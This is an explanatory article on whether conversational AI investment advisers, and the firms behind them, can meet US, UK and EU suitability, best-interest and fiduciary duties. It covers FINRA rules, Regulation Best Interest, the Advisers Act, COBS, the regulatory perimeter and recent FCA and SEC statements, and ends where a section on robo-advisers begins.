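# Can conversational AI advisers meet suitability and fiduciary duties in investing?

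## The duties of an investment adviser and the AI systems now giving advice

An investment adviser is paid to tell people what to do with their money. The client usually knows less than the adviser about the products on offer, often can't tell good advice from bad until years later, and can't easily see what the adviser earns from a particular recommendation. Lawmakers in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have responded by imposing broadly similar duties. Advisers must learn about the client, recommend only what fits, and not put their own interest ahead of the client's. Most of the wording of these duties predates conversational AI that can discuss financial decisions.

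A conversational AI adviser is a system built on a language model that talks with a person and suggests what to do with their investments. The older robo-adviser is an automated service that uses preset rules to turn answers to a fixed questionnaire into a portfolio. A conversational adviser instead accepts whatever the person types and replies with text that nobody wrote in advance. Whether such a system, or the firm behind it, can meet an adviser's duties depends on what those duties are, and they differ from one another.

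### The demand for advice

The board of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms treat their customers, asked Sheldon Mills to study how AI will affect retail finance. In *AI and the future of retail financial services*, Mills (2026) reports that only 9% of UK consumers use traditional financial advice, a problem known as the "advice gap". About £300 billion sits in accounts that pay little interest. Around 26% of people trust general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, and one UK adult in five is already open to letting AI make decisions for them. Demand is strongest for decisions that feel complex or high-stakes, namely those about debt, pensions and investments.

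The 9% measures what people do, while the 26% measures trust, so the figures don't show that chatbots have three times as many clients as human advisers. Someone can trust a chatbot and never ask it about money, or ask it about money without much trust. Not everyone in the other 91% needs an adviser, either. But the two numbers do suggest that a large group of people have no adviser and would trust a chatbot's advice. Mills also found that few people realise that formal routes to recourse won't cover them when they rely on a general-purpose tool.

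### What US brokers owe

American law divides people who give investment advice into two groups with different duties. A broker-dealer, or broker, buys and sells securities for customers or on its own account, and is usually paid when the customer trades. An investment adviser sells the advice itself, often for a yearly percentage of the client's assets. Many firms and individuals are registered as both.

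Brokers answer to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, and also to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's own supervisory body. Under FINRA's *2090. Know Your Customer*, every member firm must use reasonable diligence, in opening an account and for as long as it maintains one, to know and retain the "essential facts" about the customer and about anyone with authority to act for the customer. Essential facts are those the firm needs in order to service the account, follow any special handling instructions, understand who may act for the customer, and comply with the law. That is narrower than a newcomer would guess, since the list doesn't mention the customer's goals or fear of losses. The duty comes with the account, whether or not the broker ever recommends anything. (Banks also use "know your customer" for their identity checks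 against money laundering, which are a separate matter.)

FINRA's *2111. Suitability* requires a broker who recommends a transaction or strategy to have a reasonable basis to believe that it is suitable for the customer, given the customer's investor profile. That profile includes age, other investments, financial situation and needs, tax status, objectives, investment experience, time horizon, need for cash, risk tolerance, and anything else the customer discloses in connection with the recommendation. The product must suit at least some investors and this customer in particular, and a series of trades that are each suitable alone must not be excessive when taken together. The rule also covers explicit advice to hold a security. A broker cannot disclaim the duty, so a notice reading "this is not financial advice" would not protect a broker whose chatbot then recommended a particular fund.

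When the customer won't answer some of the questions, FINRA's guidance bars the broker from assuming the answers but allows a recommendation if the remaining facts give a reasonable basis for it.

Rule 2111 no longer applies to recommendations made to most ordinary savers, because Regulation Best Interest has covered them since 2020. It now applies mainly to recommendations made to institutions and to people who invest for business purposes, but the SEC carried its investor profile and three-part structure into the newer rule almost word for word.

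Under eCFR's *Regulation best interest*, the text in the government's online edition of federal regulations, a broker who makes a recommendation to a retail customer must act in that customer's best interest at the time, without placing the broker's own financial or other interest ahead of the customer's. A retail customer is any natural person who uses the recommendation primarily for personal, family or household purposes; there is no upper limit on wealth. The broker satisfies the general duty by meeting four component obligations:

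- Disclosure. Before or at the time of the recommendation, the broker gives the customer, in writing, the material facts about the relationship (including fees, and any limits on what the broker may recommend) and about conflicts of interest.
- Care. The broker uses reasonable diligence, care and skill to understand the risks, rewards and costs, and has reasonable grounds for thinking that the recommendation could be right for some retail customers, that it is in the best interest of this one, and that a series of recommendations is not excessive.
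- Conflict of interest. The firm keeps and enforces written policies to identify conflicts and disclose or eliminate them, and to mitigate those that tempt an individual employee. Sales contests, quotas and bonuses tied to specific securities over a limited period have to go altogether.
- Compliance. The firm keeps and enforces written policies reasonably designed to achieve compliance with the rule as a whole.

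Beyond what Rule 2111 requires, the care obligation makes a broker consider cost and forbids it from putting its own interests ahead of the customer's. The SEC's *Regulation Best Interest* (2019), a guide for small firms, adds that a broker should consider reasonably available alternatives among its own offerings, which makes the best-interest standard more demanding than suitability.

The SEC also judges the broker's care as of the time of the recommendation, not in hindsight, and the broker has no duty to monitor the account afterwards. If the broker agrees to monitor it, each review counts as a recommendation, and saying nothing counts as a recommendation to hold. A broker could unintentionally agree to this through a chat assistant. If the assistant offers to "keep an eye on" a portfolio and the customer accepts, the broker has probably committed to making a recommendation at every check.

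### What US investment advisers owe

An investment adviser owes a fiduciary duty, which is broader than a duty of suitability. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 does not define this duty. The courts and the SEC derived it from the Act's ban on fraud, and the leading case involved a newsletter.

In 1960 the publishers of a monthly report with about 5,000 subscribers bought shares on six occasions shortly before recommending them for long-term investment. Each time the price rose within a few days, and the publishers sold at a profit. They didn't tell their readers about these trades. The SEC sought an injunction to make them disclose the practice. A district court refused because the SEC had not shown that the publishers meant to injure clients or that clients had lost money, and the court of appeals agreed by five votes to four. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed in *Securities and Exchange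 Commission v. Capital Gains Research Bureau, Inc., et al* (1963). It held that a practice can operate as a fraud on clients without proof of intent to injure or of actual injury, even if the adviser honestly believed the advice was sound. Congress had wanted to eliminate, or at least expose, every conflict of interest that might incline an adviser "consciously or unconsciously" to give advice that was not disinterested.

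Regulation Best Interest's definition of a conflict also includes the words "consciously or unconsciously," so applying it to software doesn't require settling whether a language model has intentions. In its *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019), the SEC notes that simple negligence is enough to violate one of the Act's antifraud provisions, though another requires a guilty state of mind. A case against an adviser over its AI system therefore need not depend on the intentions of the adviser or the model.

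The same interpretation is the fullest official account of the duty. It has two halves. The duty of care obliges the adviser to give advice that is in the client's best interest, which includes being suitable; to seek the best execution of trades where the adviser picks the broker; and to provide advice and monitoring over the course of the relationship. The duty of loyalty obliges the adviser not to subordinate the client's interest to its own, and to eliminate conflicts or disclose them fully and fairly enough that the client can give informed consent. Consent to a conflict does not excuse bad advice, because the adviser still has to act in the client's best interest. (Advisers like to say that they put the client "first". The SEC used that word in its draft and took it out after an industry group objected, while accepting it as a plain-English version of the duty.)

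A contract can shape an adviser's fiduciary duty but can't waive it. A client who pays a one-time fee for a financial plan will probably get no monitoring, while one who pays a percentage of assets every year is entitled to considerable monitoring. A clause stating that the adviser will not act as a fiduciary is inconsistent with the Act, no matter how sophisticated the client is. In a footnote, the SEC applies all of this to robo-advisers because they are subject to every requirement of the Act, like other registered advisers. It is hard to see how a registered adviser could argue that a language model falls outside those requirements.

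Suppose a 58-year-old worker in the United States asks whether to move a workplace retirement plan into an individual retirement account. A broker who recommends the move must weigh factors such as fees, available investments and protection from creditors, and must have a reasonable basis for the recommendation when making it. If the worker retires early the following spring, the broker has no further duty unless the two had agreed on monitoring. An investment adviser with an ongoing mandate would face much the same test at the start, but must then keep checking whether the account still serves the client, and may have to make new inquiries after learning of the retirement.

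### The UK and EU tests

The UK's suitability rules are in the FCA's Conduct of Business Sourcebook (COBS). *COBS 9A Suitability (MiFID and insurance-based investment products provisions)* covers insurance-based investments, as well as business under the EU's Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID), whose rules the UK largely kept after leaving the EU. COBS 9 covers other advised business, including personal pensions.

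Under COBS 9A, a firm that gives investment advice or manages a portfolio must obtain the necessary information about the client's knowledge and experience, financial situation (including ability to bear losses) and investment objectives (including risk tolerance). It may then recommend only what is suitable, and in particular what accords with the client's risk tolerance and ability to bear losses. Risk tolerance is how much loss a client is willing to bear, while the ability to bear losses, or risk capacity, is how much the client can afford to lose. FINRA's guidance combines the two, defining risk tolerance as a customer's "ability and willingness" to lose money in exchange for greater potential returns. Separate terms are useful because a client with no other savings may be willing to risk more than they can afford to lose.

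British rules are stricter than American ones about missing client information. A British firm that fails to obtain the necessary information must not make a recommendation, while an American broker who has asked for it and got no answer may make one using the information available. The difference is smaller than it looks, since the information considered necessary in Britain varies with the service.

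The two COBS chapters also differ slightly in a way that could matter a lot for AI. Under the FCA's *COBS 9.2 Assessing suitability*, a firm may rely on what clients tell it unless it is "aware" that the information is plainly out of date, wrong or incomplete. In COBS 9A, the test is whether the firm is "aware or ought to be aware". That wording leaves open how much a firm ought to notice when its system has stored everything the client has ever typed.

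The suitability test in COBS 9A comes from Article 25(2) of the current EU directive, MiFID II, which covers the same three kinds of information. Article 25(1) requires firms to ensure that natural persons who advise on their behalf have the necessary knowledge and competence. A language model is not a natural person, so that requirement doesn't obviously apply to it. But the suitability test binds the firm itself, whatever it uses to deliver the advice.

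COBS 9 and 9A, which contain the FCA's suitability requirements, will change in about six months. The FCA's *CP26/10* (2026), a consultation that opened in March, proposed merging these requirements. The merged version would go in a new chapter, COBS 9C, according to PwC's *FCA proposes streamlined framework for pensions and investment advice* (2026). The FCA published the final rules on 2 December in *PS26/27* (2026), and they take effect on 2 June 2027, according to Wraight's *FCA finalises rules letting firms give narrower advice on single money decisions* (2026).

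The encouragement of limited scope advice is the change that matters most for a chat assistant. The FCA and Financial Ombudsman Service's *Joint Statement on Limited Scope and Ongoing Advice* defines this as a suitable personal recommendation based on a limited set of the client's circumstances, needs or objectives. The firm need only review what is relevant to the advice, and it need not use psychometric tools or long questionnaires to gauge the client's attitude to risk. A firm that limits its assistant to one question at a time therefore has less to find out about the client, though the recommendation must still be suitable.

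Alongside these rules stands the Consumer Duty, in force since 2023, under which authorised firms must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. It requires them to act in good faith, to avoid causing foreseeable harm, and to help customers pursue their financial objectives. The Duty isn't confined to advice. An assistant that never recommends anything can still put its firm in breach, for instance by leaving customers with a false idea of what a product costs. Mills judges the overall UK framework sound and expects its focus on outcomes to stretch to AI, and reports that the firms and others who responded to the review wanted clarity about the existing rules and no change of system. (Mills also helped to build the Consumer Duty, which is worth knowing when reading that verdict.)

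| Standard | Who owes it | To whom | When | Core requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Know-your-customer duty (FINRA Rule 2090) | US brokers | Every customer | While the account is open | Know and retain the essential facts |
| Suitability (FINRA Rule 2111) | US brokers | Customers outside Regulation Best Interest | At each recommendation | Reasonable basis to believe it suits the customer |
| Regulation Best Interest | US brokers | Retail customers | At each recommendation | Best interest, through four obligations |
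| Fiduciary duty (Advisers Act) | US investment advisers | Every client | Throughout the agreed relationship | Care and loyalty |
| COBS 9 and 9A | UK firms that advise or manage portfolios | Their clients | At each personal recommendation or decision to trade | Obtain the necessary information; recommend only what is suitable |
| Consumer Duty | UK authorised firms | Retail customers | In all retail business, advised or not | Act to deliver good outcomes |
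| MiFID II, Article 25(2) | EU investment firms | Clients and potential clients | When advising or managing a portfolio | The model for COBS 9A |

### How a language model produces an answer

All of these duties fall on firms and the people who work for them, but a language model may write the text that reaches the client. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The probabilities reflect training on an enormous body of text, followed by further training in which developers rewarded the kinds of answer they wanted. The picking usually involves chance, which is the most direct reason the same question can get different answers. If the model gives token *i* the score *z*ᵢ, the chance of picking it is exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) divided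 by the sum of exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*) over all tokens *j*, where *T* is a setting called the "temperature". Suppose the text so far is "You should put most of it in", and the only possible next tokens are "stocks", with a score of 2, and "bonds", with a score of 1. The software picks "stocks" about 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, and about 88% of the time at 0.5. The model then computes the rest of the answer, including the reasons for the recommendation, from text that includes the chosen word.

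Setting the temperature to zero doesn't fully remove this variation, because tiny rounding differences in the hardware can change which word the model picks when two are nearly tied. Other things also vary between two people who think they are asking the same question, including their phrasing, the earlier conversation, hidden instructions from the service's operator, search results and the model version. Many current models also reason at length before answering, which helps with arithmetic but gives two runs more chances to diverge.

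The phrase "reasonable basis to believe" in the legal standards is hard to apply to language models. A compliance officer can read a robo-adviser's preset rules and check which portfolio each set of client answers leads to, whereas a language model can give the same client different recommendations. This variation is not in itself a breach, since two competent human advisers will often recommend different funds, and both may be suitable. But the firm needs grounds for believing that unsuitable recommendations are rare, or that something catches them before the client acts.

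### Three kinds of system

Three quite different arrangements go by the name of AI advice, and the same underlying model can sit inside all of them.

A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is not built or licensed for financial advice. It may have no information about the user beyond what they have typed. Its developer is ordinarily neither a broker nor an authorised adviser and so would not owe the duties in the table, although where regulated advice begins is contested. Mills warns that such tools could shape people's financial decisions without clear oversight.

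The second arrangement is an assistant that a bank, broker or advisory firm offers to its own clients. The firm already owes these clients duties, which depend on its licence and on what the assistant tells them. Although the firm has products to sell, it usually has better information, since it can connect the assistant to account records and restrict it to products it has vetted.

In the third, a human adviser uses the model to summarise meetings, compare funds or draft recommendations, and the client hears only from the human. The duties stay with the adviser and the firm. A US investment adviser must conduct a reasonable investigation so that the advice isn't based on materially inaccurate or incomplete information, and a model's draft can be inaccurate or incomplete.

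The protection a human adviser adds depends on how much the adviser does. Mills describes a range of roles, from the operator, who uses AI as a mere tool, to the approver, who authorises actions the AI has prepared, to the observer, who only watches outcomes. An adviser who checks every draft against the client's file is close to an operator. But if an adviser clears forty drafts an hour with a click, the adviser is only nominally an approver, and the client is in much the same position as someone using the firm's chatbot, perhaps without knowing it.

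## When a chatbot's answer counts as regulated advice

The developer of a chatbot that discusses money owes an adviser's duties only if the developer is doing regulated work, which requires a financial regulator's authorisation. Lawyers call the boundary around such work the regulatory perimeter. Legislators included people who sell advice but excluded the press. A general-purpose chatbot resembles both, because it is open to the public like a newspaper but answers people individually like an adviser.

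### The American definition of an adviser

Section 202(a)(11) of the Investment Advisers Act defines an investment adviser. The law firm Debevoise's *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025) divides the definition into three elements: the person or firm must act for compensation, be engaged in the business, and provide advice, recommendations, reports or analyses on securities. In a 1987 release that lawyers still use as their starting point, SEC staff explained how they read each element.

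Advice can meet the securities element without naming a particular share, though an explanation of compound interest doesn't meet it. The staff count a suggestion to put a certain percentage of savings into growth-stock funds, and even a view on whether securities in general are better than other investments.

Compensation means any economic benefit, including a fee for a bundle of services if advice is one of them. A monthly chatbot subscription also pays for help with recipes and computer code, but on the staff's reading that doesn't obviously take it outside the definition. A free chatbot is a harder case, which may depend on whether the developer earns anything from the conversation in some other way.

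The staff consider the business element met if a firm holds itself out as an adviser, charges a clearly definable fee for advice, or gives specific advice on more than rare and isolated occasions. Advice need not be the firm's main activity. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot can deny meeting the first two criteria, but the third is harder to deny for a product with hundreds of millions of users, some of whom ask it every day which fund to buy.

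So the developer of a paid chatbot could plausibly meet all three elements. It could respond that a staff release isn't law, and that a court might read "the business of advising others" as covering only firms that set out to sell advice. It might also argue that it supplies a tool with which the user produces the advice, as with a spreadsheet. That argument is weaker for a chatbot, which can name a fund the user never entered. A developer that meets the definition would face more than a registration requirement, because the Act's antifraud section, the source of the fiduciary duty, applies whether or not an adviser is registered.

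Debevoise notes that the developer or operator of a tool that helps users place trades could also count as a broker. The law defines a broker as someone in the business of effecting securities transactions for others.

### Lowe and the publisher's exclusion

The developer's best argument may be that it is a publisher. The Act excludes the publisher of any bona fide newspaper, news magazine, or business or financial publication "of general and regular circulation". The Supreme Court interpreted this exclusion in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985).

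In 1981, the SEC revoked the registration of Christopher Lowe's advisory firm after he was convicted of offences that included misappropriating a client's funds. Lowe kept publishing newsletters with market commentary and recommendations to buy and sell, and the main one had thousands of paying subscribers. The SEC asked the courts to stop him but lost in the Supreme Court, where none of the eight justices who took part sided with it.

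The majority held that the newsletters fell within the exclusion. They were "bona fide" because they contained disinterested commentary and not a promoter's puffery, and they were of "general and regular" circulation because Lowe didn't time them to particular market events. The reasoning behind this matters more for chatbots. Congress, the majority thought, had meant to regulate personal advisory relationships, and a publisher stays outside the Act as long as its communications with subscribers remain "entirely impersonal". (The newsletter in the *Capital Gains* case came from a registered adviser, and the Court did not discuss the exclusion there.)

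A chatbot's reply is personal in the ordinary sense, because the software composes it for one user, often from facts that only that user supplied. The developer can argue that there is no relationship between persons, since nobody at the company has met the user or thought about the user's affairs. Three justices who agreed with the result in *Lowe*, but thought that Lowe was an adviser, proposed a constitutional test that bears on this argument. They asked whether the speaker claims to exercise judgment on behalf of a particular individual whose circumstances the speaker knows directly. A chatbot with a user's brokerage statements in its memory seems to meet that test, which counts against the developer, unless only a human being can know someone's circumstances.

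In *SEC v. Park* (2000), a federal judge in Illinois refused to dismiss the SEC's case against an internet stock-picker known as Tokyo Joe, who sold access to his picks. The SEC alleged that he also advised members individually by email and in a chat room. Putting the advice online did not make it a publication. *Lowe* probably protects a chatbot that gives every user much the same opinion of a company's shares, but the protection weakens as the chatbot bases its answer on more facts about the user.

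### When a broker's message is a recommendation

A broker that offers its own chat assistant is already regulated, and its duties of care and disclosure apply when a message from the assistant is a "recommendation". Neither FINRA nor the SEC has a fixed formula for deciding this. They look at the message's content, context and presentation, and ask whether a customer would reasonably take it as a call to action and whether it would influence the customer to trade. The more closely the broker tailors a message to one customer, the more likely it is to be a recommendation. Several messages together can amount to a recommendation even if none would qualify alone.

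FINRA's guidance applies equally to messages from people and from computer programs. In 2001 its predecessor, the NASD, gave online brokers examples of what counts as a recommendation. A search tool that lets customers filter shares by their own criteria doesn't count, but a system that studies a customer's past trades and sends them suggestions of particular shares does. General education and many model allocations between shares and bonds aren't recommendations either, as long as they don't come with a recommendation of a particular security.

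Most brokers that want their assistant to provide education rather than advice will instruct it to explain and never recommend. A language model may follow that instruction literally and still write that "many investors of your age choose the 2055 retirement fund", with a button underneath for buying it. The sentence states a fact about other people, but a regulator could easily treat it as a call to action because of the button.

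### What the SEC has left open

Brian Daly, who directs the SEC's Division of Investment Management, discussed the status of AI tools in a speech to a fund industry body on 3 February 2026. According to Cadwalader's *Regulatory Developments in Digital Finance, February 2026* (2026), Daly imagined a fund company offering investors an AI agent, trained on its offering documents, that could answer plain-English questions about fees, strategies, redemptions and conflicts of interest. He asked whether the model would count as marketing, whether it would have to register as an investment adviser, and how the SEC would supervise it. He called such questions "solvable" but did not answer them. Vigilant's *SEC Director of IM Discusses AI in Investment Management* (2026), a compliance firm's summary, adds the question of who is responsible when the agent's information is wrong.

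Proskauer's *SEC Division of Investment Management Director Brian Daly Signals Innovation Forward Agenda* includes the question of whether and when an AI system "may itself require registration". The Act applies to persons, including companies, so software itself can't be required to register. Any registration would fall to the company that builds or runs the system. It is much less clear which company would have to register when one firm's product uses another firm's model.

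Daly's example is a very mild case. The sponsor is a regulated company, the agent sticks to one set of documents, and the investor asks for facts. If the head of the responsible division considers even this unsettled, there is little basis for confidence about how the rules apply to a chatbot that will discuss any security with anyone.

Daly preferred to hear from firms before writing rules, and said the barrier to AI they mentioned most was enforcement and litigation risk. Simpson Thacher's *Daly Discusses the Future of E-Delivery* (2026) records an invitation to seek no-action letters, in which the SEC's staff tell a firm that they won't recommend enforcement against a plan it has described. Daly gave another keynote on 28 July. Debevoise's *Director Daly's Remarks Highlight Division of Investment Management Priorities* (2026) mainly covers electronic delivery, novel exchange-traded funds,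 the SEC's deregulatory agenda and proxy voting, and Daly appears not to have taken the February questions any further.

### The British definition

In Britain a person who carries on a regulated activity by way of business without authorisation commits a crime. A statutory instrument, the Regulated Activities Order of 2001, lists the activities. The FCA can advise the Treasury to change the list but can't change it alone. It publishes a Perimeter Guidance Manual to help firms read it, and leaves each firm to work out its own position, as it told an AI business that asked for informal help, in DRCF's *Case study 5*. (The DRCF, or Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, is a joint body of four UK regulators.)

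Mills gives the usual definition of regulated advice as a personal recommendation based on the individual's circumstances. Guidance, which needs no authorisation, gives information or narrows the options without making a personal recommendation. Under the rules, a recommendation is personal if the firm presents it as suitable for the particular client or bases it on the client's circumstances. It must also concern a particular investment, so "you should buy this fund" could qualify, but "you should hold more shares and less cash" would not. A recommendation issued only to the public isn't personal.

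Targeted support, a newer service for authorised firms, lies between the two. The firm sorts customers into groups with common characteristics and makes a recommendation designed for each group. For example, it might tell customers who have held a large cash balance for years and have no expensive debts that people in their position should consider a certain investment account. This is short of full advice, and Mills notes that it remains generalised. A language model is good at taking account of everything else the customer has mentioned, which targeted support leaves out.

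The personal-recommendation test applies to most firms that already have FCA authorisation. Parliament introduced it in 2018 so that banks and fund platforms would offer customers more help without fear of giving regulated advice. For everyone else, the older and wider test in article 53 of the Order still applies. It covers advice to an investor on the merits of buying or selling a particular investment, whether or not the advice is personal. A statement that would not be regulated advice from a bank can therefore be regulated advice from an unauthorised company.

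This wider test also has limits. Article 54 exempts advice in newspapers, broadcasts and regularly updated information services whose principal purpose is neither to give investment advice nor to lead people to deal in investments. It is the British counterpart of the exclusion in *Lowe*, and the provider of a chatbot used mainly for homework and office work might try to claim it. An overseas company that answers an unsolicited approach from someone in Britain may also be exempt.

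To count as regulated, advice must also meet the business test. Mills describes acting "by way of business" as acting continuously and for commercial purposes, which any large chatbot developer does. For investment advice, however, a separate Treasury order also requires the person to carry on the business of engaging in the activity. In its manual, the FCA interprets this to mean that the regulated activity must be a business in its own right. A firm that sells investment advice clearly meets this requirement, but one that sells a general assistant arguably doesn't, even if the assistant gives investment advice when asked.

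### The FCA's position and the case against it

The FCA says general-purpose chatbots fall outside its remit, but tools built specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within it. It reaffirmed this position in August 2026, according to International Adviser's *Young investors placing too much trust in AI, FCA says*.

The FCA acknowledges that consumers use chatbots to make investment decisions and warns that the answers may be misleading, inaccurate or out of date, but it maintains that these consumers are not receiving regulated advice. In *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, Fatchett argues that this conclusion deserves serious scrutiny. Fatchett tested it by asking a selection of widely available models for discrete financial advice, an approach that focuses on what the systems do when asked rather than how their makers describe them.

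The statute supports this challenge. The Order regulates activities and has no category for "general-purpose" products. If a chatbot tells a user that a named fund is a good buy, that is advice on the merits of a particular investment. A purpose-built tool would produce the same words, perhaps from the same underlying model. The developer also can't use the narrower test that protects banks, because it has no authorisation.

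The best legal reply relies on the business test. Under the FCA manual's interpretation, the developer would need to have a business of giving investment advice, and answering some financial questions among millions of others may not amount to one. This would also explain why the FCA distinguishes between general and purpose-built tools, which otherwise seems to have no basis. But the reply depends on how developers design and sell their products. A company that adds a dedicated finance mode, invites users to connect their bank accounts, or advertises help with investing looks increasingly like it has an investment advice business.

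If general-purpose chatbots were inside the perimeter, their developers would have to obtain authorisation or make the systems refuse a large class of questions, and many of the people who lost those answers would have no adviser to go to. Mills thinks personalised recommendations from general-purpose models could help financial inclusion. Regulated firms complained to the review that they are not allowed to offer similar personal support while unregulated platforms exert comparable influence. These are reasons for Parliament to draw the line in one place or another, but they don't establish where it is now.

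Fatchett seems to have the stronger legal argument about what counts as advice. The FCA's argument about what counts as a business is respectable but untested. The FCA's position would be easier to accept if the regulator had fully explained that reasoning and applied it to products with financial features.

### The review that Mills asked for

The first recommendation of the Mills Review, published on 6 July 2026, was that the FCA should examine general-purpose models outside the regulatory perimeter and finish within three to six months of the report's publication. The FCA would study how people use these tools for savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt. It would also bring in lawyers to examine how the advice boundary works in conversation and how the business test applies to general-purpose tools. The inclusion of the business test suggests that its application isn't obvious.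 The FCA would then amend its guidance, recommend a change in the law, or leave things as they are.

Mills also looked for ways to intervene short of full authorisation, such as the Designated Activities Regime, which lets the Treasury bring a specific activity under FCA rules without requiring everyone who performs it to hold a licence. In the review's assessment, strain on the regulatory perimeter becomes visible once AI recommends and a human decides, well before AI acts on its own. Paid placement and referral fees would add to that strain.

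No outcome had appeared by early December 2026, and the six months end in early January. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, reported on progress in an October speech, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (Rusu, 2026). *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the FCA was working six of the seven recommendations into its existing programme, but does not identify the seventh. Three days later, Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, said the regulator would not advocate legislative change around AI (*FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI*, Professional Adviser, 2026). Unless the FCA changes its position, that leaves two of the three possible outcomes, new guidance or no change.

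The FCA then published a web page on AI agents, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), on 24 November. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) describes it in detail. Some agents may need authorisation at launch, and others may need it later as they develop. Calling a business a technology provider does not exempt it, because Parliament sets the boundary of regulation. Activities that may require authorisation include payment services, credit broking, financial promotions and financial advice. The FCA concedes that questions about authorisation can be complex where a language model relies on personalised context.

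An AI system can carry out a regulated activity just by giving advice, even if it never acts on that advice. Advice is a regulated activity by itself, and Albu lists it among those that may need authorisation. Stan (2026), in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*, instead draws the line where an agent stops giving information and starts acting. That fits the FCA's main worry about agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions, but it understates how much is regulated.

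The page doesn't withdraw the FCA's earlier statement about general-purpose chatbots, but the two are slightly in tension. In August the FCA classified systems by type of product, while in November it told developers to look at what their agents do. Both tests give the same result for a chatbot that explains what a bond is, but they may give different results once that chatbot has read the user's pension statement.

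### Four prompts

The table shows how each set of rules most likely applies to four example exchanges. No court or regulator has settled the harder cases for chatbot developers, and the exemptions for information services and overseas firms might still apply in the British column.

| Prompt and answer | US broker's assistant | General-purpose chatbot, US | UK authorised firm's assistant | General-purpose chatbot, UK |
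|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What is an index fund?" A definition | Education | Not advice | Guidance | Not advice |
| "Is this company worth buying at today's price?" "Yes, the shares look cheap" | Probably a recommendation | Advice, but *Lowe* may exclude it | Not personal, unless presented as suitable for the user | Advice on the merits; the business test decides |
| "I'm 34 with 20,000 in cash. Where should I put it?" "Mostly in shares, through a global fund" | Depends how far it goes beyond a general allocation | Advice; *Lowe* is a weak defence | Guidance, until it names a fund | Not advice, until it names a fund |
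| "Here are my accounts. What should I sell?" "Sell the technology fund" | Recommendation | Advice; *Lowe* is at its weakest | Personal recommendation | Advice on the merits; the business test decides |

The second row contains the oddity in British law. An authorised bank that offers a general opinion on a share is probably not advising, while an unauthorised developer whose chatbot offers the same opinion probably is, subject to the business test. (The bank still has the Consumer Duty to think about.)

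In the third row, whether the chatbot gives regulated advice depends on its answer. A user who asks where to put some cash may get a lecture on emergency savings, a split between shares and bonds, or the name of a fund, and the law treats these differently. Because language models choose their words partly by chance, two people with the same savings and the same question can get different kinds of answer, one counting as regulated advice and the other as guidance. A human adviser can decide to give only guidance, but with a chatbot neither the user nor the developer will know in advance which kind of answer it will give.

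Users also tend to send these prompts in this order. Someone asks what an index fund is, then whether a particular one is any good, then mentions their age and savings, and finally pastes in a statement. A firm can block the last prompt with a filter, but it is harder to detect the earlier point where a general explanation becomes a suggestion. This is particularly true under American rules, where several messages that are harmless individually can together count as a recommendation.

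### What users think protects them

Most users won't know any of this, and surveys give some idea of what they believe instead. On 24 July 2026 the FCA surveyed 666 UK adults aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering buying some. It found that 44% wrongly believed AI-generated financial information to be regulated. As Katten's *Charlotte Hill Discusses FCA Findings on Young Investors* reports, 32% also expected cover from the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles customers' complaints against financial firms, or the Financial Services Compensation Scheme, which pays out when authorised firms fail. And 38% thought it acceptable to invest on the strength of AI output alone. (Grice (2026), in *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice*, puts the first figure at 40%; the other reports agree on 44%.)

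The second survey was larger and asked about a specific situation. In April 2026, researchers working for the FCA asked 5,026 consumers of retail financial services to consider a scenario in which a general-purpose AI tool gives advice about investment options. According to EconoTimes, only 40% correctly said that there was no formal route to recourse. The other 60% included people who were unsure, as well as any who believed they had protection. The two surveys measured different things in different groups, but their results are consistent. Somewhat under half of young investors hold a definite false belief, and most consumers overall don't know the correct answer.

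If the respondents were randomly drawn from their groups, the margin of error would be about four points either way for the 44% and between one and two for the 40%. The wording of the questions is a bigger worry, because respondents could take "regulated" to mean many things, including that consumer or data protection law applies to the chatbot, which would be true.

Rusu responded by asking AI providers for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" on financial information and advice. EconoTimes notes that the FCA set no deadline. It is hard to see how the FCA could enforce one against companies it places outside its remit. The November page repeats the request and, according to Albu, adds that operational safeguards should support the disclaimers.

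Whether a disclaimer would help depends on its content. In the July survey, 73% of respondents already knew that AI can give inaccurate information, and 86% understood the need to check its sources, International Adviser reported. The usual warning that chatbots make mistakes is therefore nothing new to most of them. Many don't know that nobody will compensate them, and a useful notice would have to state this plainly, near the answer, when the user is about to act on it.

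"Proportionate" is the difficult part of the request. Users soon ignore a notice that appears under every reply. Showing it only under replies that resemble advice requires the developer to automate a distinction that the FCA itself calls complex. The notice wouldn't settle the developer's legal position either, because that depends on the substance of what the user receives. If Fatchett is right, a label reading "this is not regulated advice" could be false. Even if it were, the user would gain little at first, because the ombudsman's compulsory scheme is for complaints about regulated businesses, and a developer that should have been regulated but wasn't is still not one of them.

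The European Union has relied on warnings too. In March 2025 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the national securities regulators, told retail investors that publicly available AI tools may operate without authorisation or supervision, and that their makers, unlike authorised advisers, need not act in the user's best interest. It advised them to check several sources and to be wary of any tool that promises high returns. EU law uses the same concept of a personal recommendation as British law, and it is just as hard to apply to a chatbot.

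## How the same duties were applied to robo-advisers

American regulators have had to apply an adviser's duties to software before. Robo-advisers reached the public in about 2010, and the firms behind them generally registered as investment advisers, so the fiduciary duty clearly applied. But people argued about whether a service with no human adviser could fulfill it.

### From questionnaire to portfolio

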